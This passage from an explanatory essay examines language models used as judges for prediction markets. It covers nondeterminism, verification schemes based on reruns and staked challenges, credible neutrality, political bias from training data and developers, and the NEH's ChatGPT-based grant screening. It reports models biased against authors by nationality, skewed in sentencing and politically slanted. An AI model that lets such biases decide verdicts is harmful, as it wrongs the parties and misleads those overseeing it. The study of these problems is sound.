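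The cases were deliberately hard. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because the model had weighed the arguments differently. A party that loses this way can't point to a legal error, even though it would have won in another run.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

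The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the rest of 1,253.4. Since the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, gives an extreme example:

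$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

A language model does a huge number of additions to score each possible next word. With sampling off, it picks the highest-scoring word. If two words are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference in these additions can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer.

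According to Thinking Machines, when a model answers a prompt, the order of additions changes from one run to the next mainly because the number of other requests changes. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. A verdict on Zelensky's suit could therefore depend on how many other people were using the same service at that moment. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, an article in the cryptocurrency press that criticises Hall's proposal because of this variation, gives the common explanation that a graphics processor does thousands of calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines says this explanation is mostly wrong in this case.

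Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. This change slows the model down, and in a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

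Rounding is irrelevant if the model itself changes. Most people use the leading models through a developer's servers and cannot see what runs there. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* warns that such services are "subject to silent updates". Hall suggests naming a dated version in the contract. This helps only if the developer keeps running exactly that version until the contract settles, and outsiders without the weights have to trust that it does.

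### Checking a verdict by running it again

Two companies that sell verifiable AI have published detailed remedies. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe their own employer's system, which they recommend for prediction-market judges among other uses. It works as follows:

1. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, the software, the type of graphics processor and the seed for any random sampling. The request can also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the documents that the prompt refers to.
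2. An operator, who has put up a deposit, runs the request and publishes an encrypted copy of the request and the answer, with a signed receipt.
3. For a set period, anyone may challenge the answer. A committee of verifiers then reruns the request on the same type of processor, inside secure hardware that keeps the contents private.
4. The verifiers check whether their answer matches the operator's byte for byte. If at least two-thirds of the committee report a match, the answer stands. Otherwise the operator loses the deposit, and the committee's majority answer replaces the disputed one.

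The company replaced some of the standard mathematical software with versions that always add numbers in the same order, so that the bytes would match. In 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 processors, every output matched, and the changes slowed the model by about 1.8 per cent. No outputs matched between an H100 and the older A100, so the operator and verifiers must use the same type of processor.

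The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating. If a false verdict would earn the operator $G$, the deposit is $S$, and a challenge comes with probability $\pi$, cheating loses money on average when

$$(1-\pi)G - \pi S < 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \pi > \frac{G}{G+S}.$$

If an operator stands to gain $1 million by cheating and has a $4 million deposit at stake, a challenge probability above 20 per cent is enough to deter it. If the gain is $100 million and the deposit stays the same, the probability has to exceed 96 per cent. Traders who lost a large contract would have a strong reason to challenge, but the operator's deposit still needs to grow with the bets that depend on it.

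The verifiers' votes count in proportion to their stakes, and the design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the stake. This resembles UMA's token vote, but EigenAI's verifiers decide only whether two files are identical, which is a much narrower question than whether a jacket is part of a suit, the question UMA's voters decide. Anyone who has the request and the right processor can detect a false vote by a verifier.

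Gensyn's system, described in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), needs only one honest provider. Several providers run the same job, and if their answers differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that operation. This takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If every provider cheats, the referee will accept a wrong answer. Gensyn's software also imposes the same order of additions on different types of processor, which made a small Llama model take about 60 per cent longer. A full cryptographic proof of the calculation would need no honest provider, but it takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the calculation itself.

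Both methods require verifiers to have the model. On Delphi, Gensyn's prediction market, a contract's creator can pick a general-purpose model that settles it quickly or an open-source model that takes a little longer. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* promises a receipt that anyone can check by rerunning the model, but only for contracts settled by the open-source model. Choosing a verifiable judge may therefore mean giving up the most capable one.

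Web searches also make verdicts harder to reproduce. Hall's judge looks for evidence when the contract settles, and by the next day a newspaper might have corrected its story, so a rerun could draw on different evidence. Alves and colleagues list outside tools as unfinished work and plan to add signed logs of what the tools returned. Verifiers could then give the model the same pages again. A matching verdict would prove that the original followed from those pages, but not that the search had found the right ones.

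### Proof that someone followed the rule

Gensyn has advertised more than its engineering can deliver. Gensyn (2026) announced in a press release that verifiable AI models would settle Delphi's contracts, "removing the risk of human manipulation or bias". Gensyn's Ben Fielding was more careful in The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, saying that "machine learning decisions can be fully audited and verified". Rerunning a decision can verify that the operator used the promised model and prompt, but not that either was unbiased.

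Computer scientists and lawyers drew this distinction before anyone proposed language models as judges. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) define procedural regularity as the consistent application of announced rules in each case. They point out that publishing a rule does not show that officials follow it, since a traveller pulled aside at an airport can still wonder whether an official followed the rule or acted on a whim. They propose combining cryptographic commitments, which Hall's scheme also uses, with zero-knowledge proofs, so that an authority could prove its computer applied a rule correctly without disclosing the rule. They acknowledge that none of this guarantees that the rule is good policy.

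Hall's a16z crypto essay contains a good example, although he uses it to make a different point. A contract on when the US government shutdown would end relied on the date shown on the Office of Personnel Management's website. Donald Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the agency didn't update its site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost. The rule was public, nobody changed it, and applying it again would have given the same result.

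Procedural regularity still helps people who suspect bias. The blog post *accountable algorithms* (2016), which presents the same research, calls it the basis for investigating whether a system discriminates. If an operator could swap models between the test and the real case, a test that found no bias would be no evidence about the real case. Fixing the model and the prompt makes the judge's bias measurable, unlike the bias of UMA's changing electorate.

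### What credible neutrality requires

Advocates of AI judges promise credible neutrality as well as repeatable verdicts. The phrase is common in writing about blockchains, largely because of *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*, an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2020). Buterin calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see, just from its design, that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. For example, paying two ether to whoever adds a block to the chain is credibly neutral, but paying Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code is not, even if he deserves them.

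Buterin gives four rules for designers: leave specific people and outcomes out of the mechanism, let the public verify how it runs, keep it simple, and don't change it too often. A frozen model with public weights does well on verification but badly on simplicity. Buterin's reason for simplicity is that a designer who can adjust fifty interacting parameters can probably find settings that produce any desired outcome, whereas one or two parameters leave little room for hidden privilege. Large language models have billions of parameters, so a trader could not see whom a model's judgments favour even with access to all of them.

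Buterin also argues that people who design a mechanism long before it is used cannot easily tell who will benefit, so they have little chance to help their friends. This is a good reason to trust the weights, since a developer probably trained them before anyone thought of the contract. It is a much weaker reason to trust the prompt, because someone writes it for one contract, knowing exactly what is at issue. Buterin warns that every change to a mechanism gives its designer a new chance to help friends, and a scheme that uses a new prompt for each contract changes with every contract.

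Gensyn replaces Buterin's informal test with a mathematical one. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $W$ the state of the world, including all the evidence in it, and $\theta$ the bets, meaning who holds which position and how much money is on each side. The judge's verdict $\hat Y$ is credibly neutral in Gensyn's sense if

$$\hat Y \perp \theta \mid (Y, W).$$

If you already know the truth and the state of the world, also knowing the bets must not help you predict the verdict. UMA's proposers fail this test because they can look at the bets, including their own, before proposing an outcome.

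The condition matters because Gensyn's vulnerability score, the larger of $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$ and $\varepsilon\alpha$, depends on the judge's error rate $\varepsilon$ as well as the threshold $\alpha$ for overturning its verdict. If bettors can influence the verdict, $\varepsilon$ can take any value. A verdict that is always wrong gives a vulnerability of $\alpha$, and one that is always right gives $1-\alpha$, so the worst case is

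$$\sup_{\varepsilon}\ \delta = \max\{\alpha,\ 1-\alpha\} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Thresholds of 60 per cent and 40 per cent both give 0.6. Only a simple majority achieves $1/2$. If the condition holds, a judge with a 5 per cent error rate and a 95 per cent threshold has a vulnerability of $0.95 \times 0.05$, or 4.75 per cent.

That figure is the probability of an opening multiplied by a score for how easily an attacker could use it. It is easy to misread as the chance of a wrong payout. The judge in this example still gets one contract in twenty wrong.

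Five per cent is also optimistic for many kinds of contract. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested three models on 1,189 settled Kalshi questions, giving each model the same search results. The best model was right 82.4 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence was right 83.4 per cent. Putting the vote's accuracy into Gensyn's formula gives the following results.

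| Questions | Accuracy in Kota's test | Best threshold | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,189 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 13.8% |
| Sports (269) | 92.9% | 92.9% | 6.6% |
| Politics (311) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| Crypto (59) | 66.1% | 66.1% | 22.4% |
| Companies (50) | 58.0% | 58.0% | 24.4% |

Kota's models were well behind the best available at the time, and better models with better searches would probably make fewer mistakes. The differences in accuracy between subjects are likely to matter for longer. A single threshold based on average accuracy would be too low for sports and much too high for companies, where it would protect a great many wrong verdicts.

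### A neutral judge that favours "No"

Gensyn's condition limits what a verdict may depend on, but it doesn't require the verdict to be correct. Any fixed rule therefore qualifies, including one that always answers "No". A judge that always decides for the party whose name comes first in the alphabet also qualifies, because names are part of the state of the world and the verdict doesn't depend on the bets. Accuracy is a separate requirement, usually stated as a single error rate, which can hide a strong bias toward one side.

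A judge might rule on 1,000 contracts, half of them on events that happened, and wrongly answer "No" in 9 per cent of the cases where the event happened and "Yes" in 1 per cent of those where it did not. It would make 45 mistakes against holders of "Yes" and five against holders of "No", an overall error rate of 5 per cent, as in Gensyn's example. Even if the judge never considers who has bet what and gives the same answers on every run, 90 per cent of its mistakes would hurt holders of "Yes".

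Whoever writes the prompt can produce such a lean by deciding what should happen when there is little evidence. A prompt that requires two independent sources before the model may answer "Yes" will miss some events that only one newspaper covered. Kota's system has a similar rule, which sets the answer to "No" if one of the three models fails to respond and the other two disagree. The rule seldom applies, and a default may well be necessary, but someone had to choose which side it would favor.

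A lean also weakens the security that Gensyn's theorem promises. Gensyn defines the error rate for a given true outcome, so the biased judge has two rates, and the designer must choose a threshold without knowing which will apply. At a threshold of 95 per cent, the vulnerability is $0.09 \times 0.95$, or 8.55 per cent, whenever the event has happened. The best compromise sets the two worst cases equal:

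$$0.99(1-\alpha) = 0.09\,\alpha.$$

The threshold is then about 91.7 per cent and the vulnerability 8.25 per cent, nearly double the advertised 4.75.

Gensyn's post acknowledges that errors may not be evenly spread, since models pick up bias from training and prompting, and it extends the formula to contracts with several possible outcomes. Suppose there are five outcomes and the judge errs 5 per cent of the time. If its errors fall evenly on the four wrong answers, the system's vulnerability to an attacker who has chosen one of them in advance is only about 1.2 per cent. If they all fall on the attacker's choice, it is 4.75 per cent again. A yes-or-no contract has only one wrong answer, so all the errors fall on it. Gensyn recommends auditing a judge on old contracts to find such patterns, mainly because attackers could exploit them, but the biased judge costs a holder of "Yes" money even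 if nobody attacks.

Gensyn's condition also doesn't guarantee that the evidence is accurate. In April 2026, a contract on the temperature in Paris was settled using one airport sensor, whose reading contradicted every other weather source in the city. One trader won more than $21,000, and the authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer. Because a false reading is part of the state of the world, a judge that reports it faithfully satisfies the condition, even if a bettor produced the reading. Gensyn treats the robustness of data sources as a separate requirement and has left the details for later work.

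### Can traders price in a biased judge?

Hall replies that traders who know a model's habits can "price in its foibles". We can use the biased judge to work out how far this protects them.

Let $p$ be the probability that the event happens. A "Yes" share pays one dollar if the judge says "Yes", which it does in 91 per cent of the cases where the event happens and 1 per cent of those where it does not. Ignoring fees and any later appeal, the share is worth

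$$q = 0.91p + 0.01(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.90p.$$

| Chance that the event happens | Fair price of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 cents |
| 50% | 46 cents |
| 90% | 82 cents |
| 99% | 90.1 cents |

For an event with even odds, informed traders will pay 46 cents for a "Yes" share. The discount exactly compensates them for the judge's lean, so neither side has an advantage. Hall is right about these traders. Even an uninformed buyer gets a fair price if enough informed people are trading. But those who bought "Yes" at 50 cents before the lean became known lose four cents a share, and holders of "No" gain the same amount.

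Traders must first discover the lean, and a frozen model with public weights helps because they can run it on old contracts before they bet. To distinguish a 9 per cent error rate from a 1 per cent rate with reasonable confidence, they need about a hundred old contracts of each kind, all with undisputed outcomes. The result applies only to the prompt they tested. If every contract comes with a new prompt, they have to test again each time, which may be worthwhile for professional traders but won't be for someone betting $20 on a politician's jacket.

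Even when traders price in the lean, people who use the market for information can be misled. A newspaper that reports a 46 per cent chance when the true chance is 50 is wrong by four points, and for an almost certain event it would be wrong by nearly nine. A reader who knew both error rates could recover the true probability from $p = (q - 0.01)/0.90$, but those rates vary with the subject and the prompt. With a less accurate judge, the price carries little information. If the 42 per cent error rate on Kota's company questions applied equally to both outcomes, the fair price would stay between 42 and 58 cents however likely the event was, and traders would have little reason to research the company. Hall says that distorted settlement in today's markets turns prices into "a murky mix" of the event's probability and traders' guesses about the ruling. A predictable model makes the ruling easier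 to guess, but the price still combines the two.

Outside the markets, pricing in a judge's errors can make things worse for the side it disfavours. Suppose the same judge decides insurance claims and wrongly rejects 9 per cent of the valid ones. A policyholder with a valid $10,000 claim can expect $9,100 from going before the judge. An insurer that knows the error rate can offer $9,100 to settle, and the policyholder has no better alternative. The insurer has priced in the judge's errors, as Hall predicts, and a policyholder who accepts loses $900 even though the judge never hears the case.

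## How do training data and the developer's choices enter a verdict?

An insurer can exploit a judge's lean without knowing its cause, but anyone who wants to remove the lean has to find the cause. Sometimes it is the prompt, as with a rule that requires two sources before the model may answer "Yes". In other cases, the model already has the lean before anyone writes the prompt.

A developer trains a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model to give useful answers, using written principles and people's ratings of sample answers. A bias can enter at either stage, sometimes without anyone at the developer choosing it.

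### What the web contains

The Chinese government controls much of what appears in Chinese newspapers, and some of that text reaches models built by companies it does not control, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in six linked studies, reported in *State media control influences large language models*. They gathered about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and searched for long passages from them in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

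A developer could discard every government website and still keep most of the matching text, because only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Waight and colleagues also point out that governments give their material away, while many publishers of high-quality work are making theirs harder to get. A developer that takes what is freely available will therefore collect a good deal of state media without having any preference for it. In Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post investigation, Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, says the data also tend to reflect the values of people in rich, educated, Western democracies.

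Waight and colleagues tested whether text in a training collection affects a model's answers. They further trained Llama 2 13b, a small model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents: news that the state had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web text. They then asked it in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets shifted the answers in the same direction, but less strongly. For example, the original model's answer to "Is China an autocracy?" was that it is. After training on the scripted news, the answer was that China is a people's democracy.

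Training a small model on a high concentration of state media doesn't show how much a leading model absorbs from a far larger mixture of data. The evidence on commercial models is less direct. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language, and found that commercial models portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They concede that each result could have a more benign explanation, since people who write in a language may think better of the country where most of its speakers live. But the small-model experiment makes state media a plausible cause, and the researchers found the language differences again in the newest models available when the paper appeared.

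The language of the prompt or of the news reports might therefore affect the verdict on a contract about a Chinese official, even with a model built in California. The developer chose only to train on the web, which includes text whose wording the Chinese state chose.

### Raters and written principles

In post-training, developers hire people to score sample answers according to guidelines. Usually a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these scores and then rates far more answers than people could read. The political views of the raters or of whoever wrote the guidelines could enter here. But balancing the raters politically might not be enough to prevent a lean. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, cite earlier research in which some reward models favoured left-leaning content even when researchers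 had trained them on statements verified as true instead of on human preferences.

Written principles are the most deliberate way a developer's choices enter a verdict. Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the values its Claude models should have. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company promotes one of these values, equal treatment of political viewpoints. During training, Anthropic rewards answers that reflect the constitution's values, and it adds instructions on neutrality to every conversation on its own website. A prompt author who builds a judge from the same model writes the judge's instructions and may leave these out.

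Developers do not always get the political lean they want. The social media site Gab says it built its model Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles", but in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their output.

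The developer still makes a measurable difference. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked popular models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and analysed how favourable each description was. The assessments differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home. These differences within a country suggest that developers' choices matter as well as the language of the text. Because the study compares finished models, it cannot show which choices were responsible, or whether anyone made them for political reasons.

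### Where is the middle?

Hall, who proposed AI judges for prediction markets, has also helped measure the political slant of models that might serve as judges. With the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, he asked 10,007 Americans to rate the slant of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), which reports 180,126 ratings, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

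The Post later put questions from this study to newer models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once. Claude Opus 4.8 presented only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and never only right-leaning ones, while Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. The Post asked every question five times and the shares stayed fairly stable, so repeating the questions would not have exposed the slant.

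OpenAI could not reproduce these results. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to add context, which is a reasonable complaint about a 30-word limit. A contract that requires a one-word verdict leaves even less room for context.

A Swedish study of the same companies' models produced different results. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared the just over 148,000 resulting texts with the positions of the parties in parliament. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models usually landed near the middle and favoured no single party. Only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. GPT, which did worst in the Post's test, was notable for its neutral and balanced texts.

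Part of the contrast must come from the tasks, since writing an analysis invites more balance than answering in 30 words. But the researchers also used a different political spectrum. Supporting publicly funded health care puts a model on the left in the United States but gives little indication of its politics in Sweden, so a developer that trains one model for both countries cannot put it in the middle of both.

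### From opinions to verdicts

A model that argues for higher taxes in conversation may still apply a tax statute correctly. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on political questionnaires with how they classified news articles. Closed models scored as much more culturally progressive than those with downloadable weights. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, whereas a progressive judge that took its own views as the centre would be expected to mistake them for conservative ones. The models also recognised only 19.2 per cent of far-left content and only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. Either error would be hard to predict from a questionnaire.

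Germani and Spitale tested judgments more directly. They had four models each write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, for a total of 4,800. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions. In one condition the prompt gave no author, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, to someone from France, China or the United States, or to an AI model. This is close to a swap test because only the stated author changes.

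Without an author, the models agreed with one another's statements more than 90 per cent on average. When the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China", agreement fell for all four models. The fall was largest on international politics:

| Model | Developer's country | Change in agreement on international politics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | China | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | United States | −14.2 points |
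| Mistral | France | −4.5 points (could be chance) |
| o3-mini | United States | −2.6 points |

The Chinese model, DeepSeek, marked down Chinese authors the most, so a model that reflects its creators' worldview does not necessarily favour their compatriots. One example suggests that it marked them down for departing from the views expected of a Chinese author. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 per cent agreement when it was attributed to "a person", and zero when the same statement was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

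The direction also depends on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. An adjudicator that weighs news reports or witness statements usually knows who wrote them and could make the same kind of error. But rating agreement is different from ruling on who wins, and a model might ignore the author if asked a narrower question, such as whether a meeting took place.

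The sentencing experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to a real verdict, and it indicates where some of the bias came from. When the defendant's sex made a difference, the models generally gave women shorter sentences, as human judges do in earlier studies. The models tended to give longer sentences to people with rural household registration, which also matches research on Chinese courts. The defendant's wealth significantly affected the sentence in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. Some models also reacted to facts that Chinese judgments rarely record, such as sexual orientation, and they probably learned these reactions from other text.

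In Hu and colleagues' tests, Chinese models did no better or worse than American ones. A model's country of origin seems to matter more when the model describes politicians than when it decides criminal sentences. Newer models were not clearly fairer than older ones either. However, the study mostly tested small and medium-sized models without step-by-step reasoning, so the leading models of 2026 might behave differently.

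Random variation can hide biases like these. When Hu and colleagues increased the random sampling in 12 of the models, fewer of the irrelevant facts had a statistically significant effect, although the models' training had not changed.

The same data also show a bias towards severity, whoever the defendant is. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by almost 65 months on average, and the average error was 219 per cent of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, so an average this high means that many were far too long. Changing a defendant's sex or registration would not reveal this bias, because it affects all defendants.

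### How developers measure even-handedness

Both OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for political bias and publish the scores. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer between 0 and 1 for five faults:

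- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to engage without good reason

The worst of the older models, o3, had a bias score of 0.138, and the GPT-5 models were about 30 per cent less biased than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

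OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates the rate of bias among those that do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, the rate of bias among its political responses would still be low, at under 0.2 per cent.

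OpenAI set the neutral point in this test. It wrote the principles, the questions and the reference answers it used to develop the scoring, and one of its models does the grading. If that model shares a blind spot with the models it grades, the score will not reflect it. Even the reference answers do not score zero. The test also leaves out web search, including the choice of sources, although Hall's judge would get its evidence through web search.

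Anthropic compares how a model handles requests from opposite sides. A model that writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other scores badly. Fortune (2025) reports that the company released the method in November 2025 with scores for its own and rival models, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) says that anyone may use and modify it. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 per cent. By October the three Claude 5.5 models had reached 99 per cent, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site. The site also tested two of these models itself, using a judge from outside Anthropic, and found them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that even a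 perfect 36 is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8 per cent.

This method requires Anthropic to say which requests are mirror images of each other, but not where the political centre is. Its main weakness as a test of an adjudicator is that it measures how well a model helps each side, not how it would rule between them. A model could help both sides equally well and still favour one when ruling, just as a lawyer who can write equally good briefs for either party could favour one as a judge.

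### A government's definition

In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies use. The order requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they must not favour. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That last rule is hard to apply when a model has an unintended partisan lean from the web text it was trained on, though such a lean could still make the model less than neutral.

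The order lets a customer with great buying power set the standard of neutrality, and its one example comes from the left. Schaul reports that Democrats feared the order would push AI to the right. Three months after the signing, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply. Hall similarly complains in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration demanded freedom from ideological bias without guidance on how to define or measure it, or on how to avoid sliding into censorship. He adds that, without better tools, technology executives themselves decide the models' direction.

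The pressure does not seem to have changed most chatbots much. Brookings gave seven of them political quizzes and found that only Grok had moved noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Even if a developer wanted to comply, an agency could reject its model for giving accurate answers, because these can look partisan when the facts on a disputed issue favour one side.

### Measuring without a neutral point

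Many scholars argue that political neutrality is impossible, because a position in the middle is still a position and tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Gemini gave arguments on both sides even when the Post asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. No other model offered a case for conquest, and Gemini's answer was not obviously more neutral than theirs.

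Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in 2023 to let users adjust the model, because people mean different things by "neutral". This may work for a chatbot, but two parties to a dispute cannot each adjust the judge to their taste. Buyl and colleagues think enforced neutrality is probably unachievable, according to Discover Magazine, and suggest that regulators require developers to disclose design choices that might affect a model's ideology.

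Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, defines neutrality by each side's approval instead of by a true centre. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides. Researchers can measure this with a survey. Taken strictly, though, the definition makes an answer that 60 per cent of each side approves more neutral than one that 80 per cent of one side and 75 per cent of the other approve, even though more people on both sides approve the second. Someone also has to decide what the sides are. The definition suits explanations better than verdicts, because a judge has to choose, and few people on the losing side will say that the choice included their view.

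Some biases can be measured without agreeing on any neutral point. Suppose a model rates statement $x$ from source $a$, and write the rating as

$$r(x,a) = t(x) + b + g_a,$$

where $t(x)$ is the right rating, $b$ is the model's general lean, and $g_a$ is the effect of the source. Changing only the source from $a$ to $a'$ gives

$$r(x,a) - r(x,a') = g_a - g_{a'}.$$

The right rating cancels out, so Germani and Spitale could measure the effect of attributing a text to a Chinese author without deciding whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. The effect varies by topic, as it did with Gaza, and an average over many topics can hide effects in opposite directions.

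The general lean $b$ has also dropped out, and measuring it still requires cases with known answers. Hu and colleagues could tell that their models were too severe only because they could compare them with real sentences, which were set by human judges with their own biases. But even in the suit dispute, which had no agreed answer, a trader could have run the same model on the same evidence in English and in Ukrainian. The contract could have only one outcome, so if the two verdicts differed, at least one was wrong.

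## How much does the wording of the prompt decide?

Translating the suit question from English into Ukrainian is meant to preserve its meaning, but a prompt's author can also change the meaning, and changing two or three words can alter hundreds of verdicts. In an unusually well-documented example, the US government used OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2025 to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. The grantees sued, and the lawsuit made public the prompt, many of the answers and the sworn testimony of the prompt's author.

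### One question for 1,162 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, books, archives and museum programmes. Expert reviewers, NEH staff and an advisory council normally assess applications before the NEH chair decides. Judge Colleen McMahon, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes how this changed after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" or "gender ideology". NEH staff then rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable.

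On 12 March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Neither man had experience of awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later testified that these labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views.

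Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated as not applicable. There were 1,162 of them, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), which sets out the case of the scholars' associations and writers who sued. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked the same question, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be factual, stay under 120 characters and begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by a brief explanation. The government admitted that Fox did not define DEI and that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

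Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know where the explanations came from. On 1 April, McDonald replied that the projects his staff had rated not applicable were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He urged DOGE to spare any project whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. By 3 April, Fox had sent termination notices with McDonald's typed signature. The notices cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

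McMahon says the government cancelled 1,057 of these grants because it had labelled them DEI. The plaintiffs' statement shows that Fox had combined the grants for which ChatGPT had answered "Yes" with every grant that staff had rated as carrying some risk, however low, of promoting DEI or gender ideology. The 1,057 is therefore not the number of grants that ChatGPT flagged.

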